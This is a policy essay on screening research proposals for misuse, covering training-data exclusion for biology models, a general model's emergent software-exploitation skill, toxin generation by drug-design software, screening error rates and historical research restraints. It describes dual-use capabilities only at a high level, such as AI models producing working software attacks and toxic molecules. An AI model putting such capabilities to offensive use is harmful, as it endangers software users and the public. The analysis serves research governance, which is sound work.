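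The exclusion appears to have worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the genetic sequences of the missing viruses, and its ratings of mutated proteins from viruses that infect humans did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that when someone asked the model for the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA. On bacterial and human proteins, Evo 2 was competitive with the best comparable models, and a tool built on it gave the best results so far in classifying uncertain variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

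These results are less conclusive than O'Brien's in one respect, because Evo 2 was not compared with a version trained with the viruses left in, so some of the weakness could have another cause. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents a model built for virology, points out that viruses are hard for any method because they evolve quickly and differ enormously from one another. But Bloomfield and colleagues report that a protein model called ESM3 also got noticeably worse at virus tasks when its makers left out viral proteins. They also report that further training can restore some of the ability missing from Evo 2, which supports the view that the missing data caused the weakness but also makes the exclusion a less secure safeguard.

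The exclusion did little harm to the Evo 2 project because human viruses were a small part of its study of all life. But the makers of the virology model say that a combination of technical and biosafety problems has limited the use of Evo and ESM models in their field. The biology institute among the five sample proposals would face the same difficulty, since it wants to help vaccine designers and predict new variants. If the funder told it to copy Evo 2 and leave out every virus that infects humans, it would have no project left. Whether a dangerous ability can be separated from general ones therefore depends on the project's aim as well as on the danger.

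It may be possible to divide such a project between describing existing sequences and writing new ones. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes models whose training data include human pathogens. The paper argues that these models pose substantially less risk than one like Evo, because they produce numerical descriptions for other scientists to analyse and aren't designed to write new sequences. A funder could ask the biology institute to limit its model in the same way. This would probably help, but Bloomfield and colleagues are concerned about the ability to predict more transmissible variants as well as the ability to generate them, and prediction is what the institute wants.

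A reviewer also needs to know about data that the application doesn't mention. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on Evo 2, warns that private or state-controlled datasets can leave outsiders unsure what a model can do. A model may seem safe because it wasn't trained on certain data, but that is reassuring only while nobody with that data has a copy of the model.

### Attacking software as a by-product of writing it

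Computer security provides the best evidence against separation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that is unusually good at breaking into software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning.

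Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181.

Anthropic attributes these abilities to general progress. According to Carlini and colleagues, the company did not explicitly train the model to have them, and they were a side effect of making it better at programming, at reasoning and at working without supervision. Those gains, they write, also made the model much better at repairing flaws. If this is right, there was no hazardous dataset for a reviewer to remove. A plan to build a model that writes better programs and works longer without help would not have mentioned attacks, and the company could not have removed the model's ability to carry them out without also removing much of what its customers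 wanted.

The claim deserves some caution because it comes from the developer. Anthropic also has not made the kind of comparison that O'Brien and colleagues did, by showing how an otherwise identical model performs when trained without any text on computer security. "Not explicitly trained" doesn't mean that the model never saw such text, and a general model's training data presumably includes a lot of it. Filtering it out might have reduced the ability somewhat but probably would not have removed most of it, since a security flaw is usually an ordinary programming mistake, and a model has to recognise mistakes to correct them. Anthropic's system card for the model, a document describing its abilities and safety tests, also reports a striking improvement over Opus 4.6 on many different benchmarks, which is consistent with a general cause.

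Independent tests confirm the ability, though they can't show where it came from. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

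The simulated network was an easy target in some ways, because no staff were defending it and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, based on industrial equipment. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. This was in May, about a month after the original announcement.

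The long simulation also helps explain why separation is hard here. Individual tricks can in principle be taught or withheld one by one, but a 32-step attack also requires keeping track of a goal, noticing when something has failed and trying another way. Customers pay for these same skills when they use AI agents for long office tasks.

Carlini and colleagues' account gives reason to doubt that defence can be separated from attack. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. A reviewer could reasonably have concluded that the two abilities were separate and approved more work on finding flaws. The gap narrowed sharply with the next model. Two abilities may look separate in current systems because one is harder and hasn't developed yet.

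The change can also come faster than a grant cycle. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026 and then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the faster trend. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

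### Abilities that rise together

A dangerous ability may be separable from general ability even if the two have risen together in every model tested so far. *Safetywashing* (2024) provides a way to examine whether such a correlation shows that they are inseparable, although it studied safety rather than danger. It compared dozens of chat models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and with the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A company could therefore improve its model generally and present the higher safety score as progress specific to safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

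The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2024 or earlier, but it still supports Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to measure safety relative to general ability. A benchmark whose scores correlate weakly with general capability is a better candidate for measuring something separate. But *Safetywashing* cautions that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because the test might be a poor measure.

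Correlations like these describe what happens when developers build models in the usual way, not what would happen if somebody tried to separate the abilities. Knowledge of hazardous biology probably also rises with general knowledge across ordinary models, since better models tend to know more about most subjects. But O'Brien and colleagues broke that connection by changing only the training data. For a funder, one small experiment of that kind is more useful than a correlation across fifty existing models.

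### When the safety feature is the danger

Even specialised data can be impossible to leave out. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, searched for new medicines using AI software designed to avoid toxic molecules. An arms-control conference in Switzerland invited the company to explain how such technology could be misused. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the chemist Fabio Urbina and his colleagues prepared for the talk by having the software search for toxic molecules instead. It generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including a known nerve agent.

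A drug designer needs to know which molecules would poison a patient, and a poisoner would want the same knowledge. Removing the data on toxicity would have made the company's software less useful to a criminal, but the software would also have recommended more dangerous medicines. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said the exercise "wasn't any different" from the company's ordinary work.

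Nobody made any of the 40,000 molecules, so their toxicity remained a prediction. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) calls the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarks that the world already has enough chemical agents without AI. That is a fair point about how much danger the software adds, but it doesn't make the dangerous ability any easier to separate from the general one. A tool that predicts toxicity well will help people both avoid toxic molecules and design them, however many poisons already exist.

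Urbina's group had spent decades using computers to improve health and said that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them. Among other things, they recommended that funding applications include a statement on wider effects. The Stanford applicants who wanted to predict toxic chemicals did notice the problem, but they still could not remove the dangerous knowledge, and their remedies concerned who would use the tool and how. King's College London lists similar recommendations from Urbina's group, including access to models through a controlled online service, with code and data available on request. The group also pointed out that many companies make molecules to order with few checks, which suggests that controlling manufacture might achieve more than any change to the software.

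### Biology, software and surveillance compared

Biology differs from computer security mainly in how hard it is to learn what works. Nobody can tell from a genetic sequence how easily a virus will spread, because cells and bodies are too complicated. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore consider laboratory data on how viruses behave especially important, and they base their proposed data levels on this judgment. Such data take time and skilled people to produce. O'Brien and colleagues note that even the fairly harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Computer code, by contrast, is widely available, and a developer can often check within seconds whether an attack has worked. Developers can therefore improve a model's ability to attack software without a scarce collection of past attacks.

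If more models learned to predict viral fitness from sequences alone, biology would become more like computer security, and leaving out the laboratory data would protect people less than it does now.

Surveillance is harder to classify, and the argument has to rely more on reasoning than on experiments. Many computer-vision systems need to detect people. A driverless car, for example, must detect pedestrians but doesn't need to identify them. Identification is a separate task that usually requires training on many recordings of the same people. When the system is in use, it also requires a collection of known individuals to compare with.

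A funder could therefore ask many vision projects to leave out identification with little harm to the research. This is a weaker safeguard than the equivalent in biology, where good measurements of dangerous viruses are scarce for nearly everybody, including a would-be attacker. A university department has few photographs of citizens, but a police force that issues identity cards or runs the cameras already has plenty. Leaving the photographs out of a research project therefore withholds them from the people least likely to abuse them. It may still be worth doing, since a police force would need its own engineers to add the missing part.

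| Danger | What the ability mainly depends on | What a team could leave out | Who would lose most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a worse virus | Scarce data on how viruses behave | The most sensitive virus data | Virologists and vaccine designers |
| Designing a poison | Data on which molecules are toxic | Very little | Patients, whose medicines would be less safe |
| Breaking into software | General skill at code and long tasks | Material about attacks, with doubtful effect | People who defend networks |
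| Identifying people on camera | General skill at seeing people, plus records of individuals | Training to match the same person across recordings | Those searching for a missing person |

The ability to commit everyday fraud is among the hardest to separate from general abilities. A scammer needs fluent language and a plausible story, and no dataset contains only those.

### What this means for a flag

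Flagging a project is most useful when the team can easily change it in response, and the evidence suggests that this is mostly the case when the danger depends on particular data. In biology, a reviewer can ask which viruses and measurements the team needs, and make leaving out the rest a condition of the grant. The reviewer has to set this condition before training, because afterward the team can only pay to retrain the model or suppress what it knows, which O'Brien and colleagues found much less durable than leaving the data out.

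The applicants will naturally say that they need all their data. A funder can ask them to test this on a small model before training the large one. They would train the small model twice, with and without the doubtful data, and measure both the dangerous ability and the useful one. Raw scores can mislead when guessing earns points, so the reviewer should subtract the score that chance would give:

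share of an ability removed = (score with the data − score without) ÷ (score with the data − chance score)

Suppose a genome team's pilot model scores 55 on hazardous questions when trained with the data and 30 without it, where chance is 25. Excluding the data has removed 25 of the 30 points above chance, or 83 per cent. On a test of useful biology with the same chance score, the pilot drops from 70 to 69, losing only 2 per cent of its points above chance, so the exclusion is worthwhile. Now suppose a security team leaves out material about attacks. Its pilot completes 34 per cent of simulated attacks instead of 40, and repairs 42 per cent of flaws instead of 50. Chance is zero in both cases, so the exclusion has removed 15 per cent of the dangerous ability and 16 per cent of the useful one. The reviewer would do better to leave the material in and put the effort elsewhere.

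These figures are invented, and a real pilot would have two weaknesses. Applicants could choose a test that exaggerated how much the exclusion reduced the model's usefulness. The small model might also be too weak to show a connection that appears in the large one. Opus 4.6, for example, was too weak at attacking software to show how closely attack and repair would become linked. The funder should therefore have the team repeat the measurements on the full model before publishing it.

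If a pilot finds that the dangerous abilities are hard to separate from the general ones, narrowing the project does little to reduce the danger. The security company in the sample proposals could promise that its agent would only find and report flaws, and the funder should probably accept the promise. But the restriction would apply to the product, and the underlying model would keep any skill at attacking that it had gained. The restriction would hold as long as the company ran the agent on its own servers and enforced the rule. The cheaper way to train language models and the system for automating AI research can't be narrowed by removing a dangerous dataset, because they don't have one.

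When developers can't remove a dangerous ability, they can also decide who gets it first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source programmers so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. At the time of the announcement, over 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. A funder can make a similar arrangement a condition of a grant.

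## How often would a screen be wrong, and what would errors cost?

Asking a team to leave out a dataset only helps if reviewers have picked the right team. Hazardous proposals are probably rare, so mistakes are hard to avoid. When a doctor tests thousands of healthy people for an uncommon disease, most positive results are false alarms, even if the test is good. A funder looking for a few dangerous projects among thousands would likewise flag mostly harmless ones.

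### Why most flags would be false

No one seems to have measured the error rate of a misuse screen for AI proposals, so the numbers in this example are assumptions. A funder receives 10,000 proposals, of which 20 are hazardous. Reviewers flag 80 per cent of the hazardous proposals and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, which comes to 16 hazardous proposals and 499 harmless ones. Only 3.1 per cent of the 515 flags are correct, even though the reviewers are right about 95 per cent of the harmless proposals.

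The funder then gives the 515 flagged projects a second, more careful review, which keeps the flag on 90 per cent of the hazardous projects and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. About 39 projects remain flagged, and 14 of them are hazardous.

| Stage | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by the initial screen | 16 | 499 | 3.1% |
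| Still flagged after the second review | 14 | 25 | 37% |

Most of the remaining flags are still wrong, and the screening has missed about six hazardous projects. But a funder can do much more with a group in which 37 per cent of projects are hazardous than with one in which 3 per cent are.

### When a flag justifies action

A flag that is probably wrong can still justify a cheap response. The funder should act when

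p × r × L > C

Here p is the chance that the project is hazardous, L is the expected harm if it is, r is the share of that harm the response would remove, and C is the cost of the response. L and C have to be in the same units. If one unit is $10,000 and L is 1,000, a hazardous project has an expected harm of $10 million.

Closer monitoring costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the harm. After the initial screen, it prevents 0.031 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 3.1 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile even though 97 per cent of the monitored teams are doing nothing dangerous. Refusal forgoes the good the project would have done, valued at 50 units, and removes only 30 per cent of the harm, since somebody else may do the work. It isn't worthwhile at a 3.1 per cent probability of danger, where it prevents 9.3 units of harm, but it is at 37 per cent, where it prevents about 110.

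The rule compares each response with doing nothing, but a funder can usually choose between responses. With these numbers, refusal is better than doing nothing once p reaches 17 per cent, but monitoring is better than refusal until p is about 25 per cent, because its downside is so small.

Monitoring all 515 flagged projects would give a net benefit of about 1,085 units. Reviewing them a second time and refusing the last 39 would give about 2,350 units, before subtracting the cost of the second review. The second review is therefore worth paying for if it costs less than about 2.5 units, or about $25,000, per flagged project.

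These results depend on how common hazardous projects are. Among the papers that Godbold and colleagues examined, only 0.07 per cent described dangerous experiments, little more than a third of the rate assumed here. If hazardous proposals were equally rare, 18 per cent of the projects left after the second review would be hazardous, and the funder should monitor the remaining projects instead of refusing them.

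### When nobody knows how bad the harm would be

L is the hardest number to estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) illustrates how uncertain such a figure can be. Righetti estimated the expected deaths per year from one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, then gave their own estimates.

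Their median estimate was 2,000 deaths a year, with a 90 per cent range of 100 to 68,000. This is an average over many possible years, and in nearly all of them no such attack would succeed. They also considered a future in which AI enabled another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and helped attackers plan. The median then rose to 8,000, with a range of 550 to 250,000.

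These figures estimate a worldwide risk, not the harm from one project, so a funder can't use them as L. But they show how uncertain an informed estimate can be. The top of the range for today's risk is 34 times the median, and the bottom is a twentieth of it. If L is equally uncertain, its true value could be anywhere from 50 to 34,000 when the best guess is 1,000. The table shows how much harm each response would then prevent per project.

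| Response | Cost | L = 50 | L = 1,000 | L = 34,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor after the initial screen | 1 | 0.16 | 3.1 | 106 |
| Refuse after the initial screen | 50 | 0.47 | 9.3 | 317 |
| Monitor after the second review | 1 | 1.8 | 37 | 1,244 |
| Refuse after the second review | 50 | 5.5 | 110 | 3,733 |

Monitoring after the second review is the only option that is worthwhile across the whole range. Refusing projects immediately after the initial screen is worthwhile only if L is above about 5,400.

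If L follows a lognormal curve (a lopsided curve with a long upper tail) with a median of 1,000 and the same relative spread, its average is about 7,100. To a funder who used that average instead of the median, refusing all 515 flagged projects would appear worthwhile, although 499 of them are harmless. But the average depends heavily on the most extreme values, which are the hardest to check. Even if the funder trusted it, reviewing the projects again and refusing only the 39 still flagged would bring more than three times the net benefit of refusing all 515.

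More study may not narrow the range much. In Righetti's survey, estimates of how many people could make a virus varied by a factor of about 10, estimates of the chance of an epidemic by about 100, and estimates of expected deaths by about 1,000. On some questions, two participants' ranges didn't overlap. Participants had read Righetti's reasoning before answering, which may have drawn their estimates closer together.

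Some of the missing information is also secret or was never recorded. Public records suggest about one ricin incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year there intend to use ricin.

The harm from one project also depends on what else changes. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus rises to 10 per cent and nothing else changes. They stay below 33,000 if only the share willing to try rises, to one in a million. If both shares rise to those levels, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A reviewer who judges a proposal on its own could therefore get L badly wrong even with a perfect understanding of the science.

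### A trial on 52,713 papers

The largest recent trial of automated screening used finished papers. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post work before peer review. A keyword filter searched their titles and abstracts for dangerous microbes, toxins, techniques and policy terms, and kept 2,361 papers (4.5 per cent).

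The team then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score the newest 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might help a microbe infect new species. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The team flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. It flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, including 114 that met this threshold on a criterion for dual-use research of concern. If the older papers were similar, the whole process would flag about 1 per cent of the original collection.

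That would be a manageable number to read, but nobody knows how many of the flags are correct. Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 500 bioRxiv papers that the keyword filter had rejected and 500 random papers from another site that mostly covers physics, mathematics and computing. Both groups scored close to zero, which shows that the model can do the easy part, distinguishing a paper about a dangerous virus from one about something else. Most false flags would come from harmless work on dangerous subjects, and the team had no large set of human judgements to check those against.

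The scores also depended on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the papers that passed the keyword filter an average score of 1.16 across all criteria, while a second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave them 0.19. A funder who switched models could flag a very different number of proposals without changing the rules. GPT-4.1's scores also sometimes varied across its three runs. They were consistent enough for tentative conclusions on eight of the 17 criteria, but did not meet the usual standard for firm conclusions on any.

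One sample answer that Sharma and colleagues gave the model suggests how false flags arise. It rates a study comparing how well strains of bird flu from humans, cattle and mountain lions spread between hamsters. The study gets 3 out of 5 for deliberate enhancement of a pathogen, on the grounds that differences in spread imply a potential to adapt. But the title describes only a comparison of strains. A model that follows this example will also flag researchers who measure a pathogen's danger without trying to increase it.

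Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the flagged papers are dangerous. They suggest, among other things, that biosafety committees use such tools to decide which submissions experts should read first. This seems the right use for a screen with an unknown error rate, as long as experts also read some low-scoring papers. A screen for AI proposals would need a different starting point, because a proposal for a cheaper training method has no search term comparable to a virus's name.

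### How far expert reviewers agree

The worked example assumes that the experts in its second review rarely make mistakes. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. In the study, 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research and 49 students assessed up to four real projects from a student competition in synthetic biology, the redesign of living things for new purposes. Between eight and eleven experts assessed each project, using questions adapted from US government guidance.

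The experts' risk ratings for two of the projects covered four of the five points on the scale. Their ratings varied as much as the students' did. The experts all had the government's definition of dual-use research of concern in front of them, but their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research that could meet it ranged from 3 to 100 per cent.

The experts also disagreed about what to do. The study offered eight responses, including extra training, more monitoring and stopping the project. Two experts chosen at random agreed on whether to recommend a response about 60 per cent of the time. Each expert recommended about 30 per cent of the responses on average, and two people picking that share at random would agree 58 per cent of the time, so the experts' agreement was only slightly better than chance. Agreement on whether to change or stop a project was higher, at 81 per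 cent, mainly because few experts wanted to do either.

A panel can miss an objection by chance. Two of the eight experts who answered the question wanted to stop a project involving insects. If a quarter of all experts feel that way, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 24 per cent chance (0.75^5) of including none of them. For another project, which one expert in eight wanted to stop, the chance is 51 per cent by the same reasoning. Two universities could give opposite answers to the same proposal only because their panels had different members.

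Real panels probably do better than these experts, who worked alone, couldn't question the applicants and were given borderline projects. But a second review also gets mostly borderline projects, because the initial screen has already cleared the obviously harmless ones. If the second review in the worked example kept 70 per cent of the hazardous projects and 20 per cent of the harmless ones, 111 would remain. Only 11 of those, about 10 per cent, would be hazardous, so refusal would no longer be worthwhile.

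One inexpensive improvement is for panel members to form their own opinions and share them all before discussion begins, which makes it harder for a confident colleague to sway the others.

### The number of proposals

NSF evaluated 43,532 proposals in the 2025 financial year and made 8,377 competitive awards, according to its *Budget, Performance and Financial Reporting*. These covered all the sciences it funds, so an AI screen would deal with far fewer. At the error rates in the worked example, screening every proposal would produce about 2,240 flags. If each took ten hours to review again, the work would occupy about 13 people full time. Screening only the proposals NSF was about to fund would produce about 430 flags, enough work for two or three people.

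Screening after scientific review, as NSF does in its TRUST process, saves about four-fifths of the screening work. Even so, Zhang reports that Rebecca Keiser's office was "very nervous" about giving case-by-case attention to all NSF grants.

NSF already collects about four and a half reviews per proposal. Including a question about misuse on each review form might add little work, but NSF chooses those reviewers for their scientific knowledge. The synthetic biology study also suggests that even people experienced in dual-use review would answer inconsistently.

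### Proposals written to pass

All these calculations assume that applicants don't change their behaviour. Zhang reports that Kelvin Droegemeier, who headed the White House science office in Donald Trump's first term, warned at a briefing on TRUST that applicants would probably write proposals to avoid triggering the extra process. The worrying parts of the research might then appear only in annual progress reports, which don't get the same scrutiny.

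Applicants can do this without being dishonest. A team that has seen colleagues wait months for a decision may describe its system as "multi-view object matching" rather than "recognising people across cameras", and both descriptions are accurate. Kalluri and colleagues found that computer-vision papers already call people "objects", so a reviewer might not notice anything unusual.

Suppose that careful wording gets half of the hazardous projects that reviewers would have flagged past the initial screen. The screen then catches eight hazardous projects instead of 16 but still flags 499 harmless ones, so the share of correct flags falls to 1.6 per cent. After the second review, that share is 22 per cent instead of 37, and monitoring becomes a better choice than refusal. If the teams with harmless projects learned the same wording, the funder would see fewer false flags and might think the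 screen had improved, even though it was missing more hazardous projects.

Penalties can distort applications in either direction. When NIH reviewed gain-of-function research in 2025, it told grant holders to identify any dangerous projects in their own work by 30 June and said it would accept no requests for exceptions. A researcher with a borderline project had a reason to decide that it didn't meet the definition.

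The 2026 policy also penalizes institutions for failing to report. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that institutions must evaluate all proposed and ongoing life-science research, including projects that nobody considers risky. Incorrect statements may expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A cautious university lawyer may therefore want to report almost everything, even if researchers would prefer to report nothing.

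Progress reports are a weak check because the researchers who wrote the proposal also write the reports. Annual reports arrive too late for much AI research, since a team may publish its model before the next one is due. There are also many reports to read, since about 25,000 NSF grants are running at any time if grants last three years on average. A short form with specific questions about new datasets, new users and unexpected abilities would be more useful than another general summary, and a reviewer could compare the answers with the original plan.

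Random audits of unflagged proposals would help too, but mostly by discouraging evasion. In the original example, reviewers leave 9,485 proposals unflagged, four of which are hazardous. An audit of 5 per cent of the unflagged proposals has a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of the four. Auditing a quarter, the most that the 2026 biology policy allows, would raise the chance to 68 per cent but require checking about 2,370 proposals.

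The best protection is probably to ask for facts that are hard to disguise. An applicant can easily rename a task, but if they lie about which recordings the team will train on, or who will receive the model, someone may later find out. Keiser also told the briefing that NSF's programme officers had begun to contact her office with concerns. In the vast majority of cases, her staff found no problem or could easily deal with it by having the researchers disclose more. False alarms were therefore common, but they took little work to resolve.

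### What false flags cost

In the 2025 gain-of-function review, NIH asked its infectious-disease institute, NIAID, to identify projects that might meet the government's definition of dangerous research. The staff did so, then narrowed the list to the projects they judged really met it. NIH called this narrowing inappropriate in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered the staff to submit the full initial list for a temporary pause until officials made a final decision.

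In the worked example, this would mean pausing all 515 projects instead of the last 39. NIH could reply that the executive order required it, and that a pause is milder than a refusal. But staff on short contracts may still leave during a pause, and a long experiment may have to start again.

Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and other diseases and so has a stake in the research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards. They included basic studies of how the bacterium interacts with the immune system, which researchers hoped would reveal targets for new drugs and vaccines. Memoli's letter to the White House listed another 172 awards, on tuberculosis or other subjects, for possible suspension. It is unclear how many of the projects were dangerous. Still, tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying a treatment could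 lead to many deaths even if every suspended project eventually resumed.

An extra layer of approval can cause delays even when officials refuse very little. NOTUS's *‘Graveyard for Grants’* describes a political review at NIH that left hundreds of awards waiting for senior officials, some for weeks or months. This review followed scientific review and a search for words connected with race, gender and other social subjects, and had nothing to do with dual use. But a misuse screen could create a similar queue if it sent every flagged proposal to a few senior people. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the public is only a few months behind the best AI models, a delay that long could use up all the time defenders have.

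The effect on researchers who never apply is harder to measure. Some scientists complain that dual-use rules discourage valuable work while missing research that should cause concern, and a young researcher might avoid a subject that brings extra forms and the risk of losing a grant. But funders have no record of the proposals researchers decide not to write, so they cannot tell how many people a screen deters. An anonymous survey of applicants before and after a screen begins would give a rough estimate.

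A screen is also likely to wrongly flag some of the most useful projects, because proposals for vaccines or network defence resemble dangerous ones more than the average proposal does. Refusing these projects would mean a greater loss. Suppose that one of the 39 projects left after the second review would prevent 200 units of harm by helping hospitals find flaws in their software. Refusing it would mean a loss of 250 units instead of 50, more than twice the 110 units of harm that a refusal would be expected to prevent. Monitoring it would still mean a loss of 1 unit.

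## Does holding back a line of research work?

The case for refusing the most worrying projects relied on a guess that a refusal would remove only 30 per cent of the expected harm, because somebody else might do the work. The true figure is close to zero if the refused team finds other money within a month, and may be close to 100 per cent if nobody else can do the work. Scientists and governments have held back lines of research several times since the 1970s, with mixed results. The cases differ in how narrowly people defined the work, how many groups could pursue it, whether it needed scarce materials, and how much money depended on it.

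### The NSA and cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics of codes, is the closest precedent for research on general AI methods, because anyone with the right training can do it without special materials. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that academics entering the field might publish codes it couldn't break or alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their own codes.

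In 1975, the NSA claimed that only it could legally fund cryptography research and tried to stop all NSF grants for it, according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984). NSF's lawyers found no basis for the claim. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise that followed in May 1977. An NSF programme officer agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but NSF would not accept an objection without reasons and kept the final decision.

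NSA reviewers missed at least one very important proposal, even though it was in their own field and they were probably the best-qualified reviewers in the world. An internal agency history, quoted in *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide*, records that they read a grant application from Ronald Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but the wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". The grant led to RSA, a method that lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key.

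In the summer of 1980 the NSA objected to two more NSF proposals, one from Rivest and one from Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors. It thought openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men discuss funding with the NSA instead. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* describes the proposals the agency wanted to take over as research in computational mathematics. This shows that the agency's interest extended well beyond working code machines.

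NSF funded both projects. Adleman's grant, approved that December, required him to report any results that might need to be classified and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to this wording, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, about 13 months after the NSA's letter. The intervention delayed some work and added conditions, but stopped neither project. It also deterred at least one cryptographer, who, according to Pierce, turned down an NSF grant for fear of NSA control.

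Meanwhile a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer sought a general solution, rejected compulsory review, and in 1981 agreed on a voluntary system. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would return the manuscripts promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or accept the advice. The one dissenter, George Davida, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. He had reason to be wary, because the Patent Office had placed one of his inventions under a secrecy order in 1978, though it withdrew the order two months later.

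Accounts of what happened next conflict. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982, found security implications in two, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. But Pierce, quoting a book by the journalist James Bamford, says researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. That is hard to reconcile with 46 papers, since the field published fewer than 100 a year. However, many of the 46 could have come from a few cooperative institutions such as MIT, and the total doesn't show whether the most sensitive papers were among them. The NSA itself worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

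Clifford Cocks, a mathematician working for British intelligence, devised essentially the same method as RSA in 1973. His employers kept it secret until 1997, but the MIT group found it independently within four years. If the academics had been silenced in 1977, somebody else would probably have published the method, although perhaps years later. This is a reason to doubt the suggestion in the BBC's *Geeks v government* that silencing them might have prevented the internet as we know it.

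According to Wallerstein, the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and a government agency understood their papers. These conditions were unusually good for restraint. AI has far more researchers and no agency with a comparable lead in expertise. But restraint was also difficult in the earlier field because the work needed no scarce materials and demand for it was growing, with American banks already moving some $400 billion a day by computer.

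### Asilomar

Biologists had more success with a narrower request. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria. Several of the signatories were leaders in the new technique, so the request covered their own work too.

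About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with precautions graded by risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would continue to put off the most dangerous ones. NIH turned these recommendations into rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as experience made the danger look smaller.

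Scientists seem to have respected the pause. But it lasted only seven months, covered few experiments, and came before companies had invested much in the field. The later rules met more resistance once several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard group took its experiments to Porton Down, a British government site with the high-security laboratory the rules required. The company Genentech won the race with chemically made DNA, which avoided the strictest rules on human genes. Both teams obeyed the rules, which affected where and how they worked more than whether anybody made insulin.

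### The 2014 pause on virus research

On 17 October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu in government laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for certain virus experiments. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) describes the pause as time to weigh benefits and risks. The pause covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better able to spread through the air between mammals. The federal health department, HHS, said it had stopped ongoing work under contracts but was only asking scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

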